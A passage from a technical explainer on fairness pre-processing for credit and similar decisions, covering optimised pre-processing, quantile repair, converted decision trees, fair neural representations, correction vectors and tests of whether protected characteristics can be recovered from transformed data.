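| P(outcome in group 1) / P(outcome in group 2) − 1 | ≤ ε

The distortion constraint caps the expected change to each record:

expected penalty for changing this record ≤ c

The organisation decides how large a penalty each change carries. Calmon and colleagues consider the cap on these penalties essential. Without it, the optimiser could replace each person's file with one drawn at random from the whole population. The new dataset would be perfectly fair and would look just like the old one overall, but the files would no longer describe their owners.

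The cap can also be a probability. On the Adult data, Calmon and colleagues allowed a person's age to shift by a decade with a probability of at most 5%. They banned larger shifts in age, any reduction in education and any increase in education of more than a year. A reviewer can understand these limits without following the optimisation.

The other test used about 5,000 records from COMPAS, grouped by race and sex. Moving someone to the next age band carried a penalty of 1, and moving them two bands carried 10,000. The cap was 0.5, so a record could move to the next age band at most half the time and could almost never move two. ε was 0.1.

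| Group | Recorded as reoffending, before | Recorded as reoffending, after |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

Much of this improvement came from changing the recorded outcomes. For young black men who had reoffended, the most common change was to record that they had not. The next most common was to move them from the under-25 band to the 25–45 band. A bank that did the same would record some defaults as repayments, which is hard to justify because a default is a real loss. Quantile repair does not change outcomes.

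The two constraints can also conflict. With the cap at 0.25, Calmon and colleagues found no solution once they tightened ε to about 0.2, while above 0.59 the raw data already passed. An organisation can thus learn that its fairness target and its limit on changes are incompatible before it processes any applicants. The first version of the paper did not test how the corrected data affected particular prediction models. The later version, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, reports a large reduction in discrimination with a small loss of accuracy.

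The randomness is a serious drawback in lending. Two applicants from the same group with identical files can get different corrected files, so one may get the loan and the other may not. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), which Calmon co-wrote, warns that randomised corrections may be impractical for loans because an applicant could get a different result by applying again. If a random correction lifts her over the cut-off one time in five, applying five times gives her a 67% chance of at least one approval.

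The bank could store her first corrected file and reuse it whenever she reapplies. That would stop her from gaining from repeated attempts, but it wouldn't help the other applicant with the same file. If he asked why the bank had treated him differently, it could accurately say only that the difference was due to chance.

### Converting a rule back to original units

Even if a corrected column is hard to read, the bank may be able to translate the rule it builds on that column. Take the first income example, and suppose the bank approves anyone with a corrected income of at least $3,500. That figure belongs to the third rank in each group, so the bank can state the same rule in real incomes:

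- In group A, approve incomes of at least $4,000.
- In group B, approve incomes of at least $3,000.

The decisions are identical, and a customer can check every number against her payslip.

Bearth and colleagues turned this idea into a general method with four steps:

1. Estimate how well each person would do under each available decision.
2. Replace each value in a column with its percentile within the person's group.
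3. Fit a small decision tree to the percentiles.
4. For each group, look up the original value at each percentile the tree uses as a threshold, interpolating if necessary.

Bearth and colleagues tested the method on the assignment of unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes in 2003, using a sample of 64,262 people from German-speaking cantons. The protected characteristics were sex and nationality (Swiss or foreign), which gave four groups. The tree could use only age, past earnings and whether someone had a degree. They estimated how many months each person would spend in work under each programme, and evaluated the rules on people whose records they had not used when building the rules.

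The table shows results for the 31 months after a programme starts and for the last 12 of those months. Cramér's V measures how strongly the assigned programme depends on the group, from 0 for no association to 1 for perfect association.

| Rule | Months in work, of 31 | Cramér's V | Months in work, of last 12 | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes a computer course | 17.873 | 0 | 7.756 | 0 |
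| Tree on original columns | 17.882 | 0.266 | 7.872 | 0.354 |
| Tree on corrected columns | 17.883 | 0.089 | 7.863 | 0.008 |
| Corrected tree, converted to original units | 17.884 | 0.087 | 7.860 | 0.028 |
| Black box with no fairness correction | 18.174 | 0.097 | 8.001 | 0.096 |

Over the full 31 months, correcting the columns reduced the association by about two thirds without reducing employment. The employment result is weaker evidence than it looks, because sending everyone on a computer course did almost as well as any of the trees, so a fairer tree had very little advantage to lose.

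The last 12 months are a better test. In that period, the tree on the original columns gained 0.116 months compared with assigning everyone to the computer course. The converted rule kept 0.104 of that, or about 90%, and its association was 0.028, down from 0.354 for the tree on the original columns. Converting the tree made it somewhat less fair, because the association was 0.008 before conversion. Bearth and colleagues attribute this to the random choices that the converted rule makes at some thresholds.

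In the final-year results, leaving sex and nationality out of the tree's inputs raised the association from 0.252 to 0.354.

Small changes in the averages also hide larger changes for individuals. Bearth and colleagues compared the tree on the original columns with a converted tree, for which they had corrected both the columns and the estimated benefits. Over 31 months, about 5% of people did worse under the fairer rule and 5% did better. The 185 people who lost most could each expect about two fewer months in work.

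That converted tree generally assigns people under 31 to computer courses. Older people get these courses only if their past earnings exceed a threshold, and otherwise get vocational training. The age thresholds are similar across the four groups, but the earnings thresholds and the treatment of degrees differ substantially, most of all between Swiss men and foreign women. So two people with the same age, earnings and qualifications can get different programmes because of their sex and nationality.

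These separate thresholds were already in the tree on corrected columns before the conversion, because a single percentile stood for four different amounts of money. The bank's correction to credit history similarly hid a separate cut-off for each sex. Conversion is therefore a useful check before launch. If an organisation would be unwilling to publish the converted rule, it should not use the corrected column either.

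A rule is easy to convert when it compares one column at a time with a threshold. A scorecard that awards points for each corrected dollar needs a separate points table for each group, and a complex model may have no short translation. The statistical software package mcf includes Bearth and colleagues' method, although mcf's *Fairness Extensions in Optimal Policy* describes the feature as experimental.

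### New applicants and categories

All these rules need more than the new applicant's raw file.

| Rule | Needed for each new person | Treatment of categories | Same group and same file, same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile repair | Group, and the stored values at each rank | Feldman and colleagues turn ordered categories into whole numbers and drop unordered ones | Yes |
| Regression | Group, and the stored group averages | Each category becomes a yes-or-no column, with fractional values after correction | Yes |
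| Optimised pre-processing | Group, and the stored probabilities for each record | Handles any categories, but numbers must first go into bands | No |
| Converted tree | Group, and that group's thresholds | Splits people at random when they share the threshold value | Not always |

In one version of Calmon and colleagues' method, the prediction model does not use group membership, but the transformation that prepares each file still does.

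Yes-or-no columns cause particular trouble. Suppose a file has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women own a home. Ownership is recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Regression changes a man's 1 to 0.9 and his 0 to −0.1, and a woman's 1 to 1.1 and her 0 to 0.1. Men and women now have the same average, but each of the four values occurs in only one sex, so a person or a decision tree could use the column to tell men from women.

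Bearth and colleagues' correction breaks ties at random instead. To bring home ownership to 50% among both men and women, it would record one in six male homeowners as non-owners, and one in six women who don't own a home as owners. The column would no longer reveal sex, but it would be false for those people. Converting the tree avoids these false entries, because the rule uses each person's real answer and makes the random choice only at the threshold. In one of their examples, 80% of the people exactly at a threshold take one branch and 20% take the other.

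A lender that infers race or sex may put a customer in the wrong group and so apply the wrong correction. In the first income example, a customer in group B who earns $3,000 should have a corrected income of $3,500. If the bank mistakes her for a member of group A, her corrected income will be $2,500. The model then uses a figure that is $1,000 too low, even though the file records her real income correctly. Her corrected income may also change next year while her real income stays the same, if the bank updates its ranks and other people in her group have started to earn more.

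Feldman and colleagues point out that the groups used for ranking need not be the protected ones. Their example is a Texas law under which the University of Texas admitted the top tenth of every high school class. Admissions staff needed to know an applicant's school but not her race. The approach works only to the extent that schools differ in racial make-up, and a lender that copied it could be accused of deliberately using a stand-in for race.

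Some learned methods do not need the new applicant's group. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that receives the protected characteristic for a set of reference examples but not for the person it is scoring.

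## Learning a transformation with a neural network

The rules in the previous section require knowing every new customer's group, which most US lenders could not safely use. A neural network can learn a transformation T that needs only the raw file. The bank uses its customers' sex to train the network, then applies the network to everyone in the same way. T can also combine all the columns, so it can remove signs of sex that appear only in combinations of columns. But nobody can write T down in a line or two, and a validator has to judge it by what it does to the data.

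The first networks of this kind produced hidden codes. From about 2018, researchers also built networks that produce corrected columns.

### Hidden codes

Zemel and colleagues' prototype probabilities are the easiest hidden codes to describe, because each prototype has its own income and credit history. But training places the prototypes wherever they best serve fairness and accuracy, so they may not resemble any kind of customer a credit officer would recognise. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, compared three ways of preparing data and found that the prototype method changed the data the most. Reweighing, which leaves the records unchanged and gives some people more weight in training, improved fairness more predictably.

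A fair autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a customer's file into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the file from the code and the customer's sex. Because the decoder receives the customer's sex separately, the code does not need to contain it. A penalty in training pushes the codes of men and women towards the same distribution.

Adversarial training replaces the penalty with another network, the adversary, which predicts sex from the code. Developers train the adversary to predict accurately while training the encoder to increase the adversary's errors. They often do both at once with a gradient reversal layer. Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, but this layer flips the sign of the adjustment passed from the adversary to the encoder. To aim for equality of opportunity instead of demographic parity, developers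 can train the adversary only on data from people with the favourable outcome, such as those who repaid.

An invented formula shows why the dimensions of such a code have no names. Suppose the bank first puts its columns on a common scale, and dimension 7 is

d₇ = tanh(0.9 × income − 0.6 × credit history + 0.4 × missed payments)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A high value could mean a high income, a short credit history or many missed payments. In a real network, dozens of these mixtures feed into further mixtures, and nothing in training rewards a dimension for matching an idea that people already have. Cerrato and colleagues add that training on the same data can reach several different solutions of similar quality. Even if a validator worked out a good name for dimension 7, it might not fit after the bank retrained the network.

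### A fair model trained before it sees the bank's data

The newest hidden code comes from a tabular foundation model, a network that developers train once on a huge number of tables. A user then supplies example rows with known outcomes, and the model predicts the outcomes of new rows without further training. Kenfack and colleagues built a fair version called FairTFM.

The model was trained on 300,000 synthetic tables, each with 150 rows and six columns. In each table, a randomly chosen column served as the protected characteristic, and training used gradient reversal to remove information about it. The model therefore learned to suppress whichever characteristic the user marks. A bank, for example, would mark sex in the data for its example customers and leave it out for new applicants. A weight, λ, sets how strongly the training favours fairness over accuracy.

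Kenfack and colleagues tested the model on 120 tasks from a US census survey, such as predicting who earns more than $50,000. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in demographic parity | Gap in equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5, a foundation model with no fairness training | 77.0% | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 9.4 |
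| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| FairPFN, trained for a causal definition of fairness | 69.0% | 4.3 | 6.9 |

At the lower setting, FairTFM was as accurate as logistic regression, with gaps about 30% smaller. It was four points less accurate than the best unconstrained model, though part of that loss may come from the small network Kenfack and colleagues used to build it. FairTFM had no clear advantage over older methods when age was the protected characteristic. With age protected, ordinary models trained with a fairness constraint achieved better trade-offs on equality of opportunity on income data from Alabama.

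FairTFM's code can also serve as input to other models. With sex as the protected characteristic, XGBoost reached better trade-offs on this code than on prototypes. A regression-based correction, like the one in the previous section, made XGBoost's results much less fair. Such a correction removes only linear relationships with sex, so a tree-based model can still use the remaining ones, as in the home ownership example.

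Decisions are harder to explain with FairTFM than with an ordinary hidden code. FairTFM turns each applicant into 192 numbers that depend on the example customers as well as on her own file. If the bank updates its examples, the same file can get a different code.

### An attempt to make the code readable

In *Learning Interpretable Fair Representations*, Wang, Buçinca and Ma (2024) start from examples of what a person thinks fair data should look like. For photographs of faces, these might be blurred pictures that hide race but still show a smile. They first train the encoder to produce output that resembles the examples. Then they add an adversary to remove any remaining information about the protected characteristic, and a penalty to keep the output close to the examples.

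They tested this on two sets of toy images. One contained handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the task was to tell whether a digit was above four. Colour, which stood in for the protected characteristic, matched the label in 80% of the training images but was random in the test images. The examples of fair data were the same digits without colour.

| Input to the classifier | Test accuracy | Difference in accuracy between colours |
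|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 58.3% | 53.9 points |
| Code from an earlier adversarial method | 76.2% | 2.6 points |
| Code trained on colourless examples | 78.2% | 0.4 points |

The new code scored slightly higher than the earlier one, but this is weak evidence that it is better. Wang and colleagues had flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so they calculated that the best possible model would score 75%, and both codes scored above that. In the other test, which was to recognise shapes with size as the protected characteristic, the new code reached 98.2% accuracy and the earlier one 95.3%, with the same one-point difference between groups. The researchers judged the images' readability only by eye.

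Wang and colleagues say that the method does not directly apply to tables, because it is hard to imagine what a fair record looks like when many columns are related to the protected characteristic. A bank could perhaps use quantile-repaired files as its examples, but Wang and colleagues did not try this. The encoder would learn to reproduce the repaired columns, along with any problems with their meaning.

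### Translating a file into fair columns

Quadrianto and colleagues keep the original columns. Their transformed data, T(x), must predict the outcome y, protect the characteristic s, and have the same form as x. They compare this to translating photographs from one style to another. Software normally learns to do that from examples of both styles, but there are no examples of fair files to learn from. Turning every woman's file into a man's would provide a target, but they ask who gets to decide on that direction. They want both groups to move to a middle ground.

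Their solution is to split each file into a fair part and a residual:

φ(x) = φ(T(x)) + residual

The fair part should be independent of s, and the residual should depend on s as much as possible. If the bank required only independence, the network could discard useful information along with the information about sex. Requiring the residual to depend on sex encourages the network to remove only what is related to sex.

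The fixed calculation φ turns a file into a longer list of numbers, in which complicated patterns are easier to detect. For tables, each number is the cosine of a random weighted sum of the columns. The split therefore applies to the φ values, not directly to dollars or years. If T raises a woman's income from $3,100 to $3,350, we can't conclude that $250 is the part of her income due to her sex.

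### Measuring dependence with HSIC

To measure how strongly the two parts depend on s, Quadrianto and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It compares people in pairs. If people with similar transformed files also tend to have the same sex, HSIC is high. If similarity in one respect is unrelated to similarity in the other, it is close to zero. For N people,

HSIC = trace(H K H L) / (N − 1)²

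For each pair of people, the table K gives the similarity of their transformed files, and the table L gives the similarity of their protected characteristics. H subtracts the averages, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Suppose there are two men and two women, and similarity in sex or corrected income is 1 if two people match and 0 if they don't. If both men have a corrected income of $4,000 and both women have $3,000, HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. If each income belongs to one man and one woman, HSIC is 0. The actual method measures similarity on a sliding scale, so $3,000 is more similar to $3,100 than to $4,000.

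HSIC can detect relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss, such as if women had both the lowest and the highest corrected incomes. It also works for age, for race with many categories, and for several characteristics at once.

### The training objective

The network learns by minimising

prediction loss + λ₁ × reconstruction loss + λ₂ × [HSIC(fair part, s) − HSIC(residual, s)]

The prediction loss is high when a classifier that uses T(x) gets the outcome wrong. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between x and T(x), summed over all columns and people, and it discourages unnecessary changes. The bracket is low when the fair part depends only weakly on s and the residual depends strongly on it. Quadrianto and colleagues aim for equality of opportunity, so they calculate both HSIC values only for people with the favourable outcome.

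None of the terms limits how far T can change one person's income. The reconstruction loss only penalises large changes overall, and its weight in the tabular experiment was very low, with λ₁ at 0.0001 and λ₂ at 100. The terms have different scales, so the ratio exaggerates the imbalance. Calmon and colleagues' optimiser, by contrast, capped the expected penalty for changing each record.

### Results on census data

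Quadrianto and colleagues used the Adult data to predict who earns more than $50,000, with sex as the protected characteristic. They trained on 28,222 people and tested on 15,000, repeating the experiment ten times. Using two simple classifiers, they compared the raw data, their corrected columns and a latent representation from an adversarial method. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Input | Logistic regression: accuracy | Opportunity gap | Support vector machine: accuracy | Opportunity gap |
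|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw columns | 85.1% | 9.2 | 85.1% | 8.2 |
| Corrected columns | 84.2% | 5.6 | 84.2% | 4.9 |
| Hidden code | 81.8% | 5.9 | 81.9% | 6.7 |

The corrected columns lowered accuracy by about one point and the gap by roughly 40%. They were more accurate than the hidden code and about as fair. The difference in fairness is too small to matter, since the hidden code's gap varied by more than four points between repeats. Quadrianto and colleagues gave the adversarial method the same network design and training time as their own method, which may not have suited it.

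A classifier trained on the raw data with a fairness constraint did better still, with an accuracy of 85.0% and a gap of only 1.8 points. It failed to converge in four of the ten repeats, but when it converged, the bank would have had no corrected columns to explain. The corrected columns came close to this result only when Quadrianto and colleagues combined them with reweighing, which gave an accuracy of 84.1% and a gap of 1.7 points.

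They then examined people whom the support vector machine had wrongly classified as earning below $50,000 on the raw data but classified correctly after the translation. In all ten repeats, the network had learned to treat "husband" and "wife" as signs of sex without anyone labelling them as such. It reduced the "wife" entry, which the classifier associated with low income. It left race, which is less closely related to sex, largely unchanged.

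A validator can discuss this, whereas a hidden code would have removed the same proxy without showing where it was. But the chart covers only people whose result improved, so it doesn't show how the relationship column changed for everyone else.

### The men who gained makeup

The other main experiment used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". Quadrianto and colleagues used the label "attractive" as a stand-in for an invitation to a job interview, and gender as the protected characteristic. They ran the method on the images themselves and, separately, on 38 of the attributes. The middle columns give the percentage of people labelled attractive whom the classifier identified correctly.

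| Input | Accuracy | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 80.6% | 90.8% | 57.0% | 33.8 |
| Corrected images | 79.4% | 85.2% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| Raw attributes | 79.1% | 90.8% | 50.9% | 39.9 |
| Corrected attributes | 75.9% | 87.2% | 74.8% | 12.4 |

With images, more than half of the improvement came from recognising fewer attractive women. A stronger setting narrowed the gap to 18.7 points. With attributes, most of the improvement came from recognising more men, but accuracy fell by about three points.

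In the images, the network mostly recoloured lips and eyes. The attributes showed the changes more precisely. The classifier missed 647 attractive men when it used the raw attributes, but recognised them as attractive after the correction. The correction gave 641 of these men the attribute "heavy makeup" and 639 the attribute "wearing lipstick", and removed "five o'clock shadow" from 215.

The corrected attributes are very useful for explaining the classifier, because they let an auditor see at once that it had learned to treat makeup as a sign of attractiveness, which put men at a disadvantage. However, they are false as descriptions of the men. If an employer told one of them that his heavy makeup had helped his application, the explanation would cite an attribute that the model used but that he did not have.

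Quadrianto and colleagues also report preliminary results on another face dataset, where the network changed noses. The gap between the sexes fell from 27.2 to 9.9 points, and accuracy rose from 52.9% to 60.3%.

### Correction vectors

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Interpretable Learning via Correction Vectors*, found a simpler way to stay in the original columns. Instead of producing a new file, the network produces a list of corrections, w, which a final step adds to the old file:

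z = x + w

The corrected file, z, is T(x) under another name. Cerrato and colleagues developed the idea further in 2022. It works with many existing fair networks, because it changes their structure and not their training objective:

1. Put every column on a common scale, for example by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Give the network's last layer one output per column, each of which can be positive or negative.
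3. Add a "sum layer", which has nothing to learn and simply adds these outputs to the inputs.
4. After training, convert the result back to dollars and years.

Suppose the average monthly income in the bank's data is $3,500, with a standard deviation of $1,000. The car loan applicant's $3,100 standardizes to −0.4. If the network outputs a correction of 0.25, her corrected value is −0.15, which converts back to $3,350. The bank can see that the correction is $250, but it can't explain why the network produced that amount, because the network that computes w is as opaque as before.

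The 2021 paper tested the method on COMPAS with an adversarial ranker, which orders people by risk. The average number of prior offences fell from 2.41 to 2.21 for Black defendants and from 1.58 to 1.49 for white defendants, which narrowed the gap by 12%.

In the same paper, Cerrato and colleagues consider the objection that changing someone's record amounts to "rewriting their personal history", which might be unlawful. They reply that every fair representation does this, and that correction vectors at least let people see the change and reject it. They are right that correction vectors are more open, but the corrected values still appear under a label such as "number of prior offences", which the values in a hidden code don't have.

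### Corrections from invertible flows

The 2022 work also includes a method that uses two normalizing flows, which are networks that can run backwards as well as forwards. One learns to turn the files of all customers into points on a standard bell curve, and the other learns to do the same for one chosen group, say men. To correct a file x, the bank runs it forwards through the first flow and backwards through the second. The result is T(x), and the correction is w = T(x) − x.

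Suppose income is the only column, and the applicant's income of $3,100 is 0.4 standard deviations below the average for all customers. If men average $3,800 with a standard deviation of $900, the second flow turns −0.4 into $3,440. Real flows transform all the columns together and can model distributions more complicated than a bell curve.

This simple version keeps all customers in their original order, so a woman with a low income still has a low corrected income. Any map that can run backwards keeps all the information in the data, including information about sex. Cerrato and colleagues therefore trained one dimension of the intermediate points to predict the protected characteristic, and set that dimension to zero before running the second flow.

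An example with two invented groups and two columns of data illustrated the effect. An adversarial network with a sum layer moved the groups towards each other, much as a person might have done by hand. The flow squeezed both groups almost onto a line, probably because it had lost a dimension.

### What the constraint cost

Cerrato and colleagues tested their methods on COMPAS, Adult and two other datasets. One came from a bank's marketing campaign, where the protected group was customers under 25 or over 65. The other was a 10% sample of the records of 21,792 US law students, with ethnicity as the protected characteristic.

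To find out whether the sum layer makes a network worse, they trained four existing networks with and without it: an adversarial classifier, an adversarial ranker, another ranker called DELTR and a fair autoencoder. They searched 100 settings for each version and compared fairness on 15 held-out splits of the data. The only statistically significant differences came from the adversarial ranker on the law student data, where the version with the sum layer did better on one measure of fairness and worse on another.

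The constraint does not seem to reduce fairness much, although a comparison over 15 splits could easily miss a small difference. The significance tests did not cover accuracy. In a separate comparison, the flow method had the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on all three classification datasets.

### Six models, six different corrections

For each dataset, Cerrato and colleagues chose one column in which they expected a fair correction to bring the groups closer together. The table gives the gap between the two groups' averages in that column. A negative number means the group that had the lower average now has the higher one.

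| Model | Prior offences (COMPAS) | Law school admission test score | Capital gains in dollars (Adult) | Employment variation rate (bank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.704 | 8.8 | 682 | 1.28 |
| Adversarial ranker | 0.705 | 2.2 | – | 0.73 |
| DELTR | 0.688 | 5.2 | – | 1.18 |
| Adversarial classifier | 0.680 | – | 1,470 | 0.89 |
| Fair autoencoder | 1.424 | – | 726 | 2.74 |
| Flow, for ranking | −0.018 | −10.7 | – | 9.22 |
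| Flow, for classification | 0.010 | – | 31,294 | 3.13 |

The models' corrections differed in both size and direction. The fair autoencoder doubled the gap in prior offences, raising the average from 2.56 to 3.61 for black defendants and from 1.85 to 2.18 for white defendants. The flows almost closed the gap by reducing both groups' averages to about 0.9. On the Adult data, all three models widened the gap in capital gains. The autoencoder turned the groups' averages of $610 and $1,293 into losses of more than $10,000.

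None of this was obvious from the models' fairness scores. For example, the flow with the best trade-off on Adult widened the gap in capital gains to $31,294.

Cerrato and colleagues suspect that the layers after the sum layer are the cause. If there are several, they can compensate for a strange correction, so training doesn't penalize it. The two rankers have only one layer there, and Cerrato and colleagues write that both clearly closed the gap on every dataset. Their figures don't support this for COMPAS, where one ranker left the gap unchanged and the other narrowed it by 2%. The explanation fits the results for the law students much better. The same kind of adversarial ranker had narrowed the COMPAS gap by 12% in the 2021 test, which suggests that corrections can vary from one training run to another.

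They recommend rejecting models with implausible corrections, and propose that future versions limit the size of corrections. A bank that follows this advice should decide what counts as plausible before it sees the corrections. Otherwise, it may find a reason to accept whatever corrections its most accurate model produces.

### What later work has added

By 2024, Cerrato and colleagues, who had developed correction vectors, were more cautious about fair representations in general. In their review of ten years of research, they ran eight methods on six datasets and found that the methods produced about equally fair decisions. They concluded that a bank with a single model may be better off training it under a fairness constraint, which people understand better. In their view, the one remaining advantage of a fair representation is that a trusted party can clean the data once for many users.

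Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, address that case and add the limit that correction vectors lacked. They train a network to minimise

prediction loss + λ × dependence between predictions and s

on condition that the distance between the original and corrected columns stays below a chosen budget. Users choose how to measure the distance, so they can take account of columns that must not change. The network can also alter the recorded outcomes in the training data, within a separate budget that users can set to zero.

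Sohn and colleagues penalise only the dependence of the predictions on s, because making every column independent of s removes more information than a fair prediction requires. This should allow smaller corrections, but it also means the corrected columns may still reveal a customer's sex, which could matter if someone uses them for another purpose.

They also prove limits on how much fairness can change when another user trains a different model on the corrected data. The proof assumes that the original network could imitate the new model and that small changes in the input cause only limited changes in the output. Decision trees can violate the second assumption, so the guarantee may not hold for a lender that uses XGBoost.

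US lenders face a more basic obstacle because the network takes each person's protected characteristic as an input, and Sohn and colleagues assume it will do so for new people too. Quadrianto and colleagues' translation and Cerrato and colleagues' correction vectors avoid this obstacle.

*TabChange* (Dahal, Lei and colleagues, 2026) turns a hidden code back into named columns. An adversary removes one attribute from the code, and a decoder rebuilds the record with the value the user chooses for that attribute. A tester can then see what a male applicant's file might look like if he were a woman, with related columns such as occupation adjusted to match. If the attribute has little to do with the other columns, the software changes only that entry. Compared with two alternatives, *TabChange* produced the most records that were both realistic and close to the original in 8 of 11 tests that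 changed one attribute and in 3 of 4 that changed several.

Dahal and colleagues designed this for testing models, not for making decisions. A bank could in principle rebuild every applicant's file as if the applicant were a woman and score the results. The rebuilt files would have readable columns and the bank would apply one rule to everyone, but it would also have to answer Quadrianto and colleagues' question about who chose the direction of the transformation.

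These methods are not yet standard. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), a benchmark of methods for preparing data, covers reweighing, prototypes, quantile repair and Calmon and colleagues' optimiser, but not data translation or correction vectors. The 2026 benchmark on synthetic data also omits both. Most of the evidence for learned corrected columns therefore still comes from the people who invented them.

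Another recent approach corrects the score and leaves the columns alone. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) starts from a finished model and subtracts a sum of simple functions, each of which uses one column:

corrected score = original score − (constant + g₁(income) + g₂(credit history) + …)

Training chooses the functions so that the corrected scores differ less between groups. Suppose the bank's scorecard gives one point per year of actual credit history, and the correction subtracts 0.4 points for each year above the average of 7.5 and adds 0.4 points for each year below it. The applicant has four years, so her score rises by 1.4 points, from 56.5 to 57.9. Each year of credit history now adds 0.6 points instead of one.

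The same approach works for a complex model. With an explanation method such as SHAP, the bank can update each column's contribution by subtracting the correction's contribution, without explaining the model again. The applicant's file still shows four years of credit history, and any reason the bank gives her refers to those four years.

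## Testing whether the protected characteristic can still be recovered

The protected characteristic can be recoverable from transformed data even when decisions based on that data are fair. A weak predictor can approve men and women at similar rates because it misses a difference that a stronger predictor may find in the same data. A bank that wants to share transformed data among several teams therefore has to measure leakage directly, by trying to recover each person's sex from the data.

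### The recovery test

The standard test trains new models, here called attackers, to predict the protected characteristic from the transformed files:

1. Set some people aside and build the transformation T using only the others.
2. Transform everyone's file.
3. Train several kinds of attacker on the transformed files of the people used to build T. Logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network make a reasonable minimum.
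4. Run the attackers on the people set aside and compare the predictions with their recorded sex.
5. Run the same kinds of attacker on the raw files, to see how much T has changed.
6. Repeat with new splits, and report the most successful attacker, not the average one.

The test must use attackers that T wasn't trained against. Adversarial training trains T to defeat one particular adversary, so that adversary's failure is weak evidence that others will fail. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that later users with more powerful models may recover what the original developers thought they had hidden. This is a problem for any auditor or regulator who has to certify the data, because the test can prove there is a leak but can't rule one out.

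In their 2024 review, Cerrato and colleagues ran an unusually demanding version of this test. They trained about 110,000 attackers on the output of eight methods, using software that automatically searches many model types and settings. Four of the methods used randomness or coarse rounding, and at strong fairness settings attackers did little better than guessing against them. Against the other four, which included prototypes, an adversarial classifier and a flow, attackers stayed well above chance at many or all settings. On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier made fair decisions, but attackers could still recover ethnicity from its hidden code. A bank could safely use such a model for its own decisions, but it might be wrong to share the code with others.

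### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a bank has 900 male and 100 female customers, and its transformation leaves only two kinds of file.

| Transformed file | Women | Men | Share who are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Type 2 | 60 | 840 | 6.7% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A customer with a type 1 file is six times as likely to be a woman as one with a type 2 file, but an attacker's accuracy doesn't reveal this leak. Men outnumber women in both rows, so the most accurate attacker always answers "man" and is right 90% of the time. Someone who had never seen the files could do equally well.

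The AUC reveals the leak. Here it is the chance that the attacker gives a randomly chosen woman a higher probability of being a woman than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting as half. Type 1 files belong to 40% of women and 6.7% of men, so

AUC = 0.5 + (0.400 − 0.067) / 2 = 0.667

Guessing would score 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 is also a sign of leakage, because an attacker could simply reverse the answers.

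A lender could exploit this leak by declining everyone with a type 1 file, which would produce a gap of 33.3 points in approval rates. McNamara and colleagues proved that no lender using these files could do worse:

largest gap in demographic parity = 1 − 2 × lowest balanced error rate

The balanced error rate is the average of an attacker's error rates for men and for women. The best attacker here labels type 1 files as women's, so it mislabels 60% of women and 6.7% of men. The average is 33.3%, which gives a largest possible gap in approval rates of 33.3 points. The formula works because any approval rule can be used as an attacker that labels everyone it declines as a woman. The recovery test therefore limits the gap in later decisions, but only if the bank has found the best possible attacker.

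Much early research reported only accuracy. Cerrato and colleagues added the AUC in their 2022 work on correction vectors. By that measure, the improvements in hiding group membership looked very small, and they recommended that others use the AUC too.

The AUC can still be close to 0.5 when a rare value reveals group membership. Suppose a bank has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and ten men and one woman share a corrected value. This raises the AUC only to 0.5045. But if the bank offered a premium card only to people with that value, it would select 1% of men and 0.1% of women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.1. McNamara and colleagues show that the worst possible ratio depends on the single file that most strongly reveals group membership, so a lender that monitors this ratio should also list the corrected values that identify a group most strongly.

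### Columns that pass separately and fail together

A transformation can make each column look the same across groups and still leave group membership easy to recover. This can happen, for example, with two columns of yes-or-no answers.

| Group | Column 1 | Column 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 50 |

In each of the two columns, half of each group has a 1. Quantile repair would change nothing, because it corrects columns one at a time and neither column differs between the groups. But each person's two entries match in group A and differ in group B, so a lender that approved people with matching entries would approve all of A and none of B. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) uses the same pattern to prove that two columns can be as unfair as possible together even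 when each is perfectly fair alone.

The example also shows why the recovery test needs several kinds of attacker. Logistic regression adds up weighted columns, and here it would give everyone a 50% chance of belonging to group A, which is an AUC of 0.5. A decision tree that splits on both columns would identify everyone's group correctly. Real data can behave similarly. Cerrato and colleagues chose census records from Alaska and Hawaii for their 2024 tests because their automated search predicted race from the raw columns much better than linear models did.

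Reviewers who rate columns one at a time cannot catch such combinations. Lechner and colleagues also prove that adding the same column can make an accuracy-seeking lender's decisions fairer or less fair, depending on which other columns the lender uses. This can happen even if the column by itself is unrelated to group membership.

### Why a reversible transformation keeps the information

An auditor might like to be able to reverse T and see what each applicant's file originally contained. But if each transformed file leads back to exactly one raw file, an attacker can reverse it too and then predict sex from the raw file. In the notation of mutual information,

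I(T(x); s) = I(x; s) if T is invertible

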